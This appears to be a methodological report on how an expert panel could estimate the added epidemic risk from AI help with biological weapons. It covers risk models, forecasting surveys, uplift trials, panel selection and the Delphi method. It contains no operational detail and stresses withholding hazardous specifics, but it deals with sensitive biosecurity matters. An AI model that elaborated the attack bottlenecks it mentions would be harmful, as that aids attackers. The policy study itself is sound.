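- what share of those could overcome the practical obstacles outside the laboratory
- what share would try in a given year
- how likely an attack is to cause an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths
- how many people such an epidemic would kill

Righetti drew on past cases, comparisons with other fields, interviews and a forecasting survey. He put the current risk of such an epidemic at 0.15% a year, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 1.4%. He then estimated the risk if AI had passed two tests. The first is a trial in which AI raises the share of science and engineering graduates who can complete a demanding virology procedure by 10 percentage points. In the second, a panel of judges rates the attack plans that graduates write with AI as satisfactory. Without new safeguards, the estimated risk rises to about 1% a year, with a range from 0.15%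 to 13%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

The model treats three groups of people separately. Multiplying Righetti's rounded central figures for each group gives roughly the same totals as his simulations, and shows where the increase comes from:

| Group | Annual risk now | Annual risk if AI passes both tests |
|---|---|---|
| People with doctorates in laboratory biology | 0.12% | 0.24% |
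| Science and engineering graduates | 0.03% | 0.69% |
| Everyone else | 0.01% | 0.21% |

The graduates' share of the risk grows more than twentyfold, partly because their assumed laboratory success rate rises from 1% to 11%. The rest of the increase comes from Righetti's assumption that twice as many of them would try, which no uplift study has tested. He also varied the two factors separately. Raising the graduates' laboratory success rate to 10% left expected deaths below 10,000 a year, and raising the share who try to one in a million left them below 33,000. Raising both brought expected deaths above 100,000 a year.

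The published figures are easy to misread in two ways. Multiplying the annual risk of 0.15% by the model's 2.5 million deaths per epidemic gives 3,750 deaths a year, but the published figure is 2,000, probably because 2.5 million is a mean, raised by a few enormous epidemics, while 2,000 is a median. An elicitation team should tell experts which of the two it wants. The table of results also labels the factor for practical obstacles as the share of people who would be caught or stopped, but the calculation uses it as the share who would succeed. An expert who followed the label would therefore raise the risk estimate by expecting more people to be stopped. Organisers can catch such mistakes by having a few outsiders answer a draft and explain what they took each question to mean.

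Six subject experts and five superforecasters (generalist forecasters with a measured record of accuracy) reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their medians were a little lower than Righetti's, at 0.1% a year now and 0.6% if AI passes the tests. In several cases, two reviewers' 90% ranges for the same factor did not overlap. The group's ranges also widened along the chain, from about tenfold for the number of capable people to a hundredfold for the risk of an epidemic and a thousandfold for expected deaths.

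The close medians are weaker support than they seem, because the reviewers had read a draft with Righetti's reasoning before they answered. The detail probably made their answers better informed, but it may also have moved their estimates closer to his. He acknowledges this trade-off.

### How finely to split

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues at SaferAI, December 2025) sets out a more general method. The analyst chooses a scenario, splits it into factors, and estimates each factor as it would be without AI. The factors cover how often people try, how likely the whole sequence of steps is to succeed, and how much harm follows. The analyst then chooses indicators of what AI can do, asks experts how each level of ability would change the factors, and combines everything by simulation. Murray and colleagues intend the method for biological weapons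 among other risks, but have tested it mainly on cyberattacks.

Splitting a step into smaller factors makes each one easier to estimate and shows which matters most. But an expert who judges a large step as a whole can draw on a general sense of how such attempts turn out, including routes that no analyst would list. If the analyst splits that step into five, the estimates leave out some of those routes. Each expert may also imagine a different way of doing each part, so the combined estimate may not describe any possible attack. Murray and colleagues keep splitting until an expert can estimate each piece, and they leave out steps that an attacker could skip or that count the same failure twice.

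Experts may need up to a month of part-time work for a single model, which is a lot to ask of scientists who serve on a treaty panel alongside their jobs. Such a panel could start with three or four factors and split only the one that causes the most disagreement.

The method partly accounts for dependence between factors. Each run of the simulation takes all of its factors from the same expert, so one person's pessimistic view of attackers' skill is never combined with another's optimistic view of defences. Murray and colleagues do not model the link between the chance of success and the number of people who try, although they would expect one. A Bayesian network could represent this link in a diagram where arrows show which factors depend on which, with probabilities attached. But Jackson and colleagues note that large networks are hard to compute and require experts to supply many more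 numbers.

Murray and colleagues prefer to measure what AI can do with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. They consider uplift studies more comprehensive, but expensive and soon out of date. They ask experts to suppose that a certain task is the hardest one a model can solve, meaning that it succeeds more than nine times in ten at that task and usually fails at harder ones. The experts then estimate how likely a given step of an attack would be with that model's help. Benchmarks are cheap and quick to update, but the February 2026 studies showed that novices' laboratory results can fall far short of what test scores suggest.

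### Questions that begin with "if"

In a conditional question, an expert estimates a probability on the assumption that something else is true. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, used conditional questions to connect AI test results to the risk of an epidemic. Working with the Forecasting Research Institute, they surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The participants estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then estimated it again under 13 assumptions about what AI could do.

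In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the risk for 2028 at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% on the assumption that AI would match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test in the first quarter of 2026. The question specified both dates. The superforecasters' results were similar.

The participants also judged safeguards. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make a living influenza virus. That estimate fell to 0.4% if developers also kept their models closed and protected them against misuse, and the law required companies selling synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. On those medians, the safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk, though this is a forecast that nobody has observed in practice.

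Experts may estimate a higher risk on the condition that a model passes the test because such a model can probably do other worrying things, or because passing by early 2026 would mean that AI is advancing fast. Their conditional estimates therefore don't show that passing the test would itself cause the added risk.

Most participants thought that AI would not match the top team on the virology test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and outscored 94% of the virologists on questions chosen to suit their own specialities.

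The experts gave the 1.5% figure for a situation most of them thought was years away, so it can't be treated as their estimate after that situation arrived early. They could reasonably have decided that the danger was greater than they had believed, or that the test was a poorer sign of danger. Parry and colleagues surveyed a different group after o3's result, and the median was again 0.3%. The comparison is loose because their definition was slightly broader, also counting outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage, but it gives no sign that forecasters had moved to the higher figure. A panel that uses conditional questions should survey its experts again once a condition comes true.

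### The spread behind the medians

The Forecasting Research Institute published its medians with confidence intervals. The intervals show how much the median might change with another sample of experts, and they can be narrow even when the experts disagree widely. Righetti, who used the same survey for his model, reports that estimates of novices' success in the laboratory ranged over several orders of magnitude. On another question, the answers formed two clusters with little between them.

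In the later survey by Parry and colleagues, the median forecast for the overall risk was 0.3%. A quarter of the forecasters answered 0.005% or less and a quarter answered 1% or more, so even the middle half of the group ranged from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 100. A government told only the median would not know how much the forecasters disagreed.

Some of the spread in the estimates may come from how the questions were worded. On the question where answers formed two clusters, Righetti found that participants were unsure whether to account for public health measures, and he gave the answers little weight. He also suspected that a few very high estimates of how many people would attempt an attack came from misreading the question. Finding such problems in a trial run wastes much less work than finding them after 68 people have answered.

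Parry and colleagues also asked questions that connect the repeat-trial result to the overall risk. If 5% of novices completed the core tasks, the median forecast for a major outbreak in 2028 was 0.3%. It was 0.7% if 25% succeeded with AI and only 5% without it, and 1.3% if half succeeded. In these forecasts, a fivefold increase in novices' laboratory success roughly doubles the risk. A panel could combine its experts' answers to the repeat-trial question with their answers to conditional questions like these instead of building a six-factor model, but it would lose the explanation that the factors provide.

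### The evidence file

Before anyone answers, the organisers need to give every expert the same evidence in the same form. A workable evidence file has one page for each study, with the same entries in the same order:

- who took part, and how many were in each group
- which models they used, and whether the safety filters were on
- what the comparison group could use
- the task, the time allowed and the main outcome, with a note on whether the researchers chose that outcome in advance
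- the raw result for each group, with its range of uncertainty
- later corrections, and any staff or graders shared with other studies
- how the study differs from the target question

For the Active Site trial, the result would read "4 of 77 with AI, 5 of 76 without". For the computer-based study, it would read "about 17 correct answers per 100 with AI, about 5 without". The first result counts people, and the second counts answers. The last entry takes the most thought. The only important difference between the Active Site trial and the repeat-trial question is the age of the models. A trial in which biologists with doctorates wrote protocols differs from that question in nearly every way, and an expert may decide that it deserves little weight.

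An advising expert could write the pages, and each research team could check the page on its own study for errors. Phrases such as "minor uplift" should appear only with a number. The organisers also need a cutoff date for new studies, because a study published halfway through the elicitation would otherwise reach only some experts.

It is harder to decide when to show experts other people's forecasts. The median forecast of 7% for a 2026 repeat is relevant, but experts who see it before making their own estimates may stay close to it. Williams and colleagues collected forecasts without showing participants Righetti's estimates, whereas Righetti's own reviewers saw everything. A panel can get some of the benefits of both approaches by giving experts the studies at the start and withholding existing forecasts until each expert has recorded a first estimate.

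Experts do not always accept the numbers they are given. Murray and colleagues altered three of twelve probabilities, and the reasons given for them, before sending all twelve to a cybersecurity reviewer, who objected to all three. This is encouraging, but it was one person checking figures in a familiar field. A biologist estimating how many people would attempt an attack has much less to check a number against.

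### Keeping hazardous detail out

Asking expert biologists what prevents a novice from making a biological weapon might produce a dangerous document. The risk grows with the quality of the elicitation, because experts who explain their estimates well will name the obstacles that matter and the ways around them. Breaking the question into finer parts adds to the risk. Murray and colleagues value this approach because it reveals the critical bottlenecks, where defenders should concentrate, but an attacker could learn from the same information.

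Careful wording can provide much of the protection against disclosing hazardous information. The question about repeating the trial concerns harmless stand-in tasks, and experts can answer it with a percentage and a comment on how novices learn. Questions can mention "the procedure in the trial" without describing it, and a type of outcome, such as an epidemic above a certain size, without naming an agent. No question should invite experts to propose a method, rank pathogens or say which safeguard is easiest to defeat.

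Experts' written reasons need more careful handling than their numerical estimates. For most questions, a reviewer with security training could read the reasons before other experts see them. For the few most sensitive questions, the panel could collect estimates without written reasons, though the experts would learn less from one another and outsiders would find the answers harder to judge.

Righetti left out specific pathogens and strategies, and offered further details only to some decision-makers on request. As a result, most readers cannot check his 20% chance that an attack would grow into an epidemic, which rests largely on private conversations. This would be a bigger problem for a treaty panel, because its reports go to every member state and some governments will distrust a number if only others have seen the basis for it. The panel would do better to base its main conclusions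 on questions where it can publish the reasons for the answers in full.

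## Choosing the experts

The panel needs expertise in laboratory virology, weapons programmes and intelligence, AI evaluation, trial statistics and forecasting. To answer the repeat-trial question, an expert has to judge how beginners cope in a laboratory, how much AI models have improved since mid-2025, and how much the number of successes among 77 people could vary by chance. Estimating how many people attempt a biological attack takes different knowledge, of past weapons programmes and of what intelligence services have learned about those who tried.

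Few people have more than one of these kinds of expertise. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop thought that meaningful estimates require people who know both the risk and AI development, and that such people are very rare. Jackson and colleagues expect practical knowledge of AI to become more common. Until it does, a panel has to divide the expertise among several members and rely on the evidence file to teach each of them the basics of the other areas.

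### Reputation and accuracy

The obvious ways to choose a virologist are to pick an eminent one or to ask other virologists for a name. In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) tested how well this works. They ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand with 123 people from fields such as medicine, epidemiology and ecology, ranging from newcomers to people with decades of experience. After short introductions, participants privately rated themselves and one another from 0 to 10 on how well they would answer questions in their field. They then estimated five to ten quantities that the organisers could check, discussed the answers, and estimated again.

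Participants largely agreed about who the best experts were. In each workshop, people's ratings of themselves correlated with their colleagues' ratings of them at between 0.68 and 0.94, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. This held even among near-strangers who had heard each other speak for about a minute. But the ratings were a poor guide to accuracy. The correlation between standing and accuracy ranged from -0.22 to 0.39 in the first round and from -0.12 to 0.47 after discussion, where a negative value means the better-regarded experts were less accurate. None of these twelve correlations was statistically significant.

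Hanea and colleagues cite this study and a 2015 study by Mellers and colleagues as evidence that peer recommendation and credentials do not correlate with the quality of judgments about uncertain facts. That is slightly too strong for the six workshops. The groups were small, and a handful of questions measures accuracy only roughly. Nine of the twelve correlations favoured the better-regarded experts, and the average, weighted by workshop size, is about 0.18 in both rounds. Reputation may therefore help predict accuracy, but a correlation of that size would account for only about 3% of the variation in accuracy.

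*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* reports a similar pattern among 76 people, most of whom had previously given expert advice on the Great Barrier Reef. Their performance did not clearly differ by title, employer, age or how the organisers had found them. However, the 54 who had published at least one paper or technical report had better statistical accuracy than the 22 who had not.

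Burgman and colleagues accept that experts usually estimate facts in their own field better than lay people do. Credentials can help screen out people who don't know the subject, but they are a weak way to rank those who do, and Burgman and colleagues recommend testing for that purpose. They note that experience improves judgment most where feedback is quick and clear, as in weather forecasting. A virologist soon learns whether an experiment has worked, but nobody gets regular feedback on estimates of how many people will attempt an attack. Experience should therefore count for more on laboratory questions than on the number of attempted attacks.

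### How many experts, and how different

If eminence predicts so little, organisers lose little accuracy by choosing a varied panel instead. Hanea and colleagues recommend a mix of specialities, ages, genders and levels of experience as a rough proxy for differences in how people think about the problem. They know of no research that identifies the best mix.

The evidence on how many experts to choose is firmer. According to Hanea and colleagues, simulations and experiments suggest that 5 to 12 people are enough for a fairly stable equal-weighted average. In smaller groups, one unusual answer has too much influence. If three experts expect 8% of novices to succeed and a fourth expects 80%, the average is 26%, compared with about 15% if nine experts say 8% and one says 80%.

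Beyond 12 experts, each extra person improves the average estimate very little. If the experts' errors were independent, averaging five estimates would reduce the typical error to 45% of a single expert's, averaging ten would reduce it to 32%, and averaging twenty to 22%. Experts with similar training tend to make the same errors, so in practice the improvement levels off sooner. Large groups also make discussion difficult. The usual advice is to have a panel of four to ten people and recruit a few more in case some drop out.

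### The case for and against superforecasters

Superforecasters have a measured record of accuracy, which most scientists lack. They are used to expressing beliefs as probabilities, and their careers rarely depend on whether AI turns out to be dangerous. Some participants in the workshop on AI risk said well-calibrated generalists can compete with specialists on certain estimation tasks.

Others doubted that this would hold for a subject so technical and new. Jackson and colleagues regard it as an open question whether superforecasters can usefully estimate how much an AI model's abilities would help with a particular step of an attack. A strong general record does not guarantee accuracy on this subject, since most forecasters overestimated how many novices would succeed in the Active Site trial. A government that disliked the panel's result could also complain that people with no training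 in biology had helped to produce it.

On balance, a panel of ten should include two superforecasters. With equal weighting, they would have a fifth of the influence. The analyst could publish the average with and without them, and the panel should decide in advance which average is its main result.

The workshop also discussed using language models to simulate experts. Some participants objected that the approach is new and has little evidence to support it, but many wanted to test it because human experts are scarce and expensive. A panel on AI risk should be more cautious still, because the simulated expert might run on a model made by a company whose products the panel is assessing.

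### How the World Health Organization recruited

In 2013 and 2014, the World Health Organization (WHO) ran an expert elicitation that faced problems much like those of a treaty panel. It wanted to know what share of certain illnesses people catch from food, rather than from water, soil, animals or one another, in each of 14 regions of the world. Most countries had no suitable data. *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food* (Hald, Aspinall and colleagues, 2016) describes how the organisers found and selected the experts.

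The organisers began with members of WHO's advisory group on foodborne disease and with international food-safety networks. They used snowball sampling, in which these contacts nominated other experts, who could nominate more, and stopped when they had enough candidates for panels of about 8 to 12 people. Each candidate supplied a CV, a declaration of interests, and details of their education, experience and the regions they knew. Candidates also said which panels would suit them. WHO assessed the declarations, and the leaders of the advisory group's task forces made the final selection. Neither those leaders nor members of the task force in charge of the study could serve as experts.

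Expert elicitations often select people by their publications. Hald and colleagues decided against relying on publications alone because doing so would have excluded public-health field workers and food-safety professionals in developing countries. A treaty panel chosen only by publications would similarly exclude people who manage laboratories or train technicians.

WHO approached 299 people, and 103 completed the paperwork. It turned down one for lack of experience and two for possible conflicts of interest. Of the 100 it enrolled, 72 gave usable answers, and most of the others ran out of time. At that rate, organisers would need to enrol 14 people to get ten usable sets of answers.

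The organisers formed 19 panels, one per hazard, with 6 to 15 members each. Experts on ten panels estimated the shares for the whole world, while those on the other nine estimated them for the regions they knew. Facilitators interviewed the experts remotely in five languages.

This screening did not ensure good individual judgment. *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation* (Aspinall, Cooke and colleagues, 2016) reports that only 4 of the 72 experts (6%) reached the usual minimum score for statistical accuracy on the calibration questions, compared with 29% of experts in other studies of this kind. It attributes the low scores to the constraints of the study, which used remote interviews and experts who had never done such an exercise. The equal-weighted average of each panel was still acceptably accurate, though its ranges were wide.

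WHO repeated the exercise for its 2026 estimates and added a public call for experts. More than 850 people applied, according to *Structured Expert Judgment Findings Informing World Health Organization Foodborne Disease Estimates 2026* (Nane, Hald and colleagues, 2026). The organisers judged academics and practitioners by separate criteria and excluded anyone who worked in industry. They used answers from 160 experts.

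Even then, some regions had fewer experts than others. Pires, Mughini-Gras and colleagues (2026), in *World Health Organization attribution of burden of foodborne diseases to transmission pathways*, report that 83 experts gave estimates for the Americas and 43 for South-East Asia. Where fewer than four experts had answered for a region, the analysts used answers from similar regions. Nane and colleagues acknowledge that this biased some estimates towards conditions in richer countries.

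A treaty panel should also combine snowball sampling with a public call. Snowball sampling depends on peer recommendations, and in a field as small as AI and biology these would quickly lead back to the same few organisations. A public call reaches other people, but the organisers would still have to search actively in regions that produce few applicants.

All screening should end before anyone gives an estimate. Pires and colleagues explain that, in WHO's process, scientific task forces reviewed the preliminary estimates and asked experts with outlying answers to justify them and, if necessary, revise them. WHO could then exclude people it judged to lack expertise. This may be reasonable for food poisoning, where biology rules out some answers, but in a dispute about weapons it would give governments a way to remove estimates they disliked.

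### People with a stake in the answer

Some of the best-informed candidates have a stake in the result. The panel could exclude them, seat them with that stake publicly declared, or call them as witnesses who present evidence and answer questions but give no estimates. International bodies already divide work in similar ways. *Do Researchers Benefit Career-wise from Involvement in International Policy Guideline Development?* (2025) describes how 131 people had separate roles in WHO's 2021 air quality guideline, including evidence review, guideline development and external review.

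The researchers behind the disputed uplift studies know details that never reached their papers, and excluding them would waste that knowledge. If they sat on the panel, however, they would be estimating how well their own conclusions will hold up. *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?* gives some reason to worry about this. When researchers assessed studies in their own speciality, 63% of their forecasts gave at least a 75% chance of successful replication, compared with 51% when they assessed other studies. They were no more accurate in their own speciality, and possibly a little less. This optimism is presumably stronger when researchers judge their own studies, and they might also run the repeat trial and so affect its result. The uplift researchers should therefore be witnesses rather than panel members, and the panel should hear someone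 from the Active Site team and someone from the team that reanalysed its data in the same session.

Employees of AI developers may have seen unreleased models and unpublished tests, but their income depends on the company's success. Declaring this interest would tell governments that an employee's estimate might be biased, but not by how much. Developers' staff, too, should therefore be witnesses rather than give estimates, and whatever they present should go into the evidence file for every expert to read.

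Grantees and contractors are a harder case, because several of the field's specialists have worked on developers' trials. Excluding everyone who has ever taken a developer's money could leave nobody qualified to judge AI evaluations. A workable compromise would be to exclude people who currently receive funding from a developer or own shares in one, and require everyone else to declare past funding. The panel should ask the same questions of people whose organisations raise money by warning about biological risks, since they have an interest in a high estimate.

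Officials who hold classified information cannot explain their estimates. If one of them gives a much higher estimate than everyone else for the number of attempted attacks, the others cannot tell whether it comes from good intelligence or a bad guess. A declaration would not help, and these officials would make poor witnesses because they cannot discuss the evidence. It would be better to exclude them from estimating and invite governments to add unclassified summaries to the evidence file. Historians and retired inspectors who can work from open sources could take their place.

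The panel can hardly exclude states' nominees, because under the October 2025 draft each state could send an expert to the Review Group. Disclosing who nominated each expert adds little when everyone already knows. The main danger is that a nominee will follow instructions from home. The panel could reduce this danger by choosing among nominees on published criteria and publishing their estimates without names, so that a government could not easily check how its nominee had answered. Anyone who has to represent a government's position should appear as a witness rather than give estimates.

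States can be consulted at another stage. WHO consulted its member states on the 2026 estimates, and they could supply additional data, but the task forces decided whether those data met the scientific criteria (Lake, Devleesschauwer and colleagues, 2026, *WHO estimates of the global, regional, and national burden*). The advisory group behind that work had 26 independent members, and the treaty panel's proposed Reporting Committee would have 25 scientists. The committee could supervise an elicitation in much the same way and leave the estimates to others.

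### A sample panel of ten

The panel below could answer the repeat-trial question and estimate the factors in a small model of the wider risk. Members could decline questions outside their knowledge, as long as at least five people answered each one. No two members should come from the same organisation, and no more than three from the same region. Four reserves, screened in the same way, could replace members who drop out.

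| Seat | Reason |
|---|---|
| Virologist who trains beginners | Has seen how often novices fail at practical work, and why |
| Virologist from a country with few advanced laboratories | Can judge whether results from a well-equipped trial would hold in poorer conditions |
| Laboratory manager or biosafety officer | Has practical experience that a list of publications would not show |
| Historian of weapons programmes | Can compare the help AI gives with the obstacles that past programmes faced |
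| Retired inspector or threat analyst who can work from open sources | Can estimate how many people might try |
| AI evaluator with no current funding from a developer | Can judge how much the models have improved since mid-2025 |
| Researcher who studies how people use AI | Can judge whether novices will get more out of the models than they did in 2025 |
| Statistician with experience of small trials | Can judge how much a result based on nine successes might owe to chance |
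| Superforecaster | Has a measured record of accuracy and no stake in the studies |
| Superforecaster from another part of the world | Makes the panel less dependent on one generalist's view |

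## The Delphi method

The Delphi method replaces a meeting with a series of anonymous questionnaires. Researchers at RAND devised it around 1950 to estimate, for the US Air Force, how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to damage the United States beyond repair.

According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, Olaf Helmer and Norman Dalkey asked seven experts, four of them economists, to estimate how many bombs a nuclear attack on the USA would require. The first estimates ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs, and the last from 167 to about 360. RAND kept the report secret for ten years. Dalkey and Helmer (1963) then described the method in a journal article, *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, and gave its aim as obtaining the "most reliable opinion consensus" of a group.

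The highest answer started at 100 times the lowest and ended at about twice the lowest. But nobody could check whether the right number lay between 167 and 360, and people still argue about whether experts who converge this way also get closer to the truth.

### The steps of a modern Delphi

Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, lists three basic features: nobody learns who gave which answer, the organisers control what the experts hear between rounds, and the group's answer is a statistic. A treaty panel could run a Delphi by email in five steps:

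1. Each expert reads the evidence file and sends the facilitator an estimate with written reasons.
2. The facilitator returns a summary showing the median, the spread and the main arguments for higher and lower answers, without names.
3. Each expert answers again and explains any change.
4. The facilitator repeats steps 2 and 3 until the group meets a stopping rule.
5. The analyst reports the final median and how far the answers spread around it.

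The second step gives the facilitator much influence, because a careless summary can make one side's case look weak. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, dealt with this by giving their experts the original comments and charts of all the answers as well as a summary. A panel on biological weapons would have to screen the comments before sharing them.

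*Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes four questionnaires in which experts whose estimates fell outside the interquartile range (the middle half of the answers) had to defend or reconsider them. This brings out the reasoning behind unusual views. It seems fairer to ask everyone for reasons, though, because dissenters can avoid the extra work by moving towards the middle.

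Organisers can stop after a fixed number of rounds, when the answers stop changing much, or when enough experts agree. The last rule is risky because organisers keep asking experts to reconsider until they agree. A committee of the US National Academies examined a "modified Delphi" on how infectious certain agents are to humans. The experts had voted until they reached an undefined "consensus" or completed three cycles. The committee could learn almost nothing about how the analysts had then used the individual answers.

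Dalkey found that most of the convergence happens between the first and second rounds, which suggests that two rounds are usually enough. More people also drop out when there are more rounds. Saeri and colleagues ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of their 272 experts completed all of them.

### The repeat-trial question over two rounds

Suppose ten experts answer the repeat-trial question about novices using the best models of late 2026. The invented numbers in this table are the experts' 50% quantiles for the percentage of the AI group that would complete all three core tasks.

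| Expert | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | J | K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 14 | 20 | 25 | 40 |
| Round 2 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 12 | 16 | 25 | 15 |

In the first round the median is 9%, and the middle half of the answers ranges from 5% to 20%. Experts with low estimates write that novices will fail at the hands-on work whatever the model tells them. Those with high estimates reply that newer models no longer give some of the bad advice that misled novices in 2025. K's comment shows that K misread the question and counted novices who finish any one of the three tasks.

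The facilitator repeats the definition in the summary, and K lowers their estimate from 40% to 15%. H lowers theirs to 16%, explaining only that the others probably know more about laboratories. J has watched beginners work with current models and stays at 25%.

The median is now 10%, and the middle half of the estimates runs from 7% to 15%, a range about half as wide as before. Both revisions narrowed the spread, but K's corrected a mistake, while H's added no new evidence.

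Suppose that someone runs the trial and 14 of 77 novices (18%) succeed. The second-round median is one point closer to this result than the first-round median was, but the middle half of the answers no longer includes 18%. In this example, Delphi slightly improved the group's best estimate but made the group look more certain than it should have been. A panel should therefore publish both rounds.

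The middle half of the experts' best estimates shows only how much those estimates differ. To show the full uncertainty, including the effect of chance on a single trial, the report must also include each expert's 5% and 95% quantiles.

### Variants

In Dalkey and Helmer's version, the organisers seek consensus, and many later organisers have done the same. That aim suits a group that has to agree on one text, such as a list of symptoms that define a disease.

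Murray Turoff introduced the policy Delphi in 1970 to bring out the strongest opposing views on a policy and the reasons for them. The facilitator looks for points of disagreement, and the process can succeed even if the group is still split after the final round. A treaty panel could use a policy Delphi to compare safeguards, a topic on which members disagree about costs and values as well as facts.

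The European Food Safety Authority's 2014 guidance adapted Delphi for uncertain quantities. Experts give quantiles in every round instead of a single number. After the last round, the analyst averages their distributions with equal weights, so the experts never have to agree. In the invented example, if J's range ran from 8% to 50%, the upper part would still count in the final distribution. This version fits the repeat-trial question best because the result shows both how unsure each expert is and how much the experts differ.

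### How accurate is it?

In RAND's early experiments, Dalkey found that accuracy tended to rise with each round on questions whose answers he could check. In a further series, reported in *The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969), anonymous feedback did only slightly better than face-to-face discussion. Later work at RAND got much larger gains from other changes, such as bigger groups and more information.

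The standard review is by Rowe and Wright (1999), *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*. They compared Delphi groups with the simple average of estimates from people who never interact. Delphi was more accurate in 12 studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. It was more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and less accurate in one, again with two ties. They found that Delphi had no consistent advantage over other structured procedures.

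Such a count shows how often Delphi did better, but not by how much. Rowe and Wright also warned that the typical laboratory version differs from the original design in how much the members know and what feedback they get. They suspected that a well-run Delphi with real experts might do better than the laboratory version, but few studies had tested this.

A later experiment found smaller differences. Graefe and Armstrong (2011), in *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets on an estimation task*, had 227 people answer ten factual questions. Overall, the four methods did not differ significantly in accuracy. Delphi was more accurate than face-to-face meetings on two questions and matched them on the other eight. It was also more accurate than a simple average of separate estimates. A panel can reasonably expect a modest improvement from a second round.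 None of this evidence comes from questions such as how many people will attempt a biological attack.

The method's harshest critic was Harold Sackman, who also worked at RAND. In *Delphi Assessment* (1974), he judged it by the standards psychologists apply to tests and experiments, and concluded that it was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated. He objected that organisers chose "experts" unsystematically, that experts' answers often looked no different from lay people's, and that reports presented raw opinion as systematic prediction. He wanted rigorous questionnaires and experiments instead.

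Peter Goldschmidt and Joseph Coates replied to Sackman in 1975. Goldschmidt agreed that many Delphi studies were poor, but blamed the people who ran them rather than the method. Coates argued that Sackman had missed the point, since Delphi is a way to reach considered judgments where no scientific answer exists.

Goldschmidt's reply has held up fairly well, because later experiments give Delphi some support when organisers run it carefully. Coates's reply does not help a treaty panel much, because if the panel publishes a probability, governments will want to know how often such probabilities turn out right, which is what Sackman asked for.

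### Consensus thresholds

In many Delphi studies, researchers declare consensus once a set share of the experts agree. Diamond and colleagues (2014) reviewed 100 studies in *Defining consensus* and found that 98 claimed to assess consensus but only 72 defined it. Among definitions based on percentage agreement, the median threshold was 75%. That figure is a convention, and there is no evidence that a group becomes reliable when three-quarters of its members agree.

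The invented example shows that meeting such a threshold can mean little. Suppose the organisers had promised to declare consensus once 75% of the experts were within five percentage points of the median. Six of the ten met this test in the first round and eight in the second, so they would have reported a consensus between 5% and 15%, a range that excludes the trial result of 18%. If A had stayed at 3% instead of moving to 5%, a difference of fewer than two novices in 77, only seven experts would have met the test and there would have been no consensus.

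Dropouts also affect the figure. If H and J had left before the second round and the others had given the same answers, seven of the remaining eight would have been within five points of the new median of 9%, and agreement would have been 88% instead of 80%. A panel that uses a threshold at all should count dropouts and report how they answered before leaving.

### The 2015 survey on biological weapons

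The closest precedent for a treaty panel is a Delphi survey of 59 American experts on the threat of biological weapons. Boddie, Watson and colleagues published it as *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat* in *Science* in August 2015. The team came from the UPMC Center for Health Security and the University of Maryland, and had support from the US Department of Homeland Security. They argued that weighing the security risks of biological research requires first judging how likely biological weapons are to threaten a country.

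That December, Crystal Boddie presented the results in Geneva to the member states of the Biological Weapons Convention. Boddie (2015) explained in *Assessing the Biological Threat* that analysts rely on expert opinion here because there are few historical cases and intelligence is limited. The experts worked in fields including biology, public health, biodefence, counterterrorism and arms control. They answered anonymously over two rounds, with feedback in between.

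The team asked how likely a large-scale attack was within ten years, who would most likely carry it out, which broad classes of agent the attacker might use, and how likely intelligence services were to give a usable warning. The team also asked whether some research meant to assess biological threats should be off limits.

The experts still disagreed after two rounds. Boddie told the diplomats that there was "large disagreement among US experts about the threat". In her chart, the experts' estimates of the chance of a usable warning range from 5% to 75%, and no more than 11 people gave any one value. A government would plan its defences very differently if the chance were 5% than if it were 75%.

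The experts thought a state was significantly less likely to use biological weapons than terrorists or other non-state groups were, particularly if the state acted openly. They rated religious extremists the most likely attackers, but not significantly more likely than other non-state groups. The experts could be wrong even where the differences were significant, and experts from other countries might have answered differently.

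In the one large majority, 51 of the 59 experts (86%) said that there should be a "red line" for threat research, but few of them said where it should be. This would have counted as a consensus under a 75% threshold, although the 51 could have had very different lines in mind. A second paper by the same team, *Expert Views on Biological Threat Characterization for the U.S. Government*, looked for principles and safeguards to guide such research.

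The ten years have now passed without a publicly known large-scale attack. An expert who put the chance of an attack at 10% gave this outcome a 90% probability, while one who put it at 90% gave it only 10%, so the outcome favours the lower estimates. But a single outcome is very little evidence for judging 59 people, and the survey had no calibration questions to add to it.

### Two Delphi studies from 2026

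Two recent Delphi studies cover AI and biological weapons, but neither estimated how much AI helps people in a laboratory. For *Improving governance in the age of synthetic biology*, Sabra, Frieß and colleagues (2026) consulted 13 biosecurity experts from Germany, Austria and Switzerland, some of whom attend the Convention's working group. After interviews in early 2024, 12 of the experts completed two survey rounds. They ranked large language models and AI tools for designing proteins among the most relevant technologies converging with synthetic biology, and agreed that regulation would not keep pace with the field. The panel included no AI specialist, and Sabra and colleagues say in hindsight that one might have been an asset.

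Most of the experts did not substantially change their judgments between rounds. The study still reports a good deal of agreement, partly because it counts a "weak tendential consensus" whenever 75% of the answers fall within three neighbouring points of a scale. Twelve people choosing answers at random on a five-point scale would meet that standard a little more than half the time. The study's "strong" version allows only two neighbouring points, and random answers would meet it about 6% of the time.

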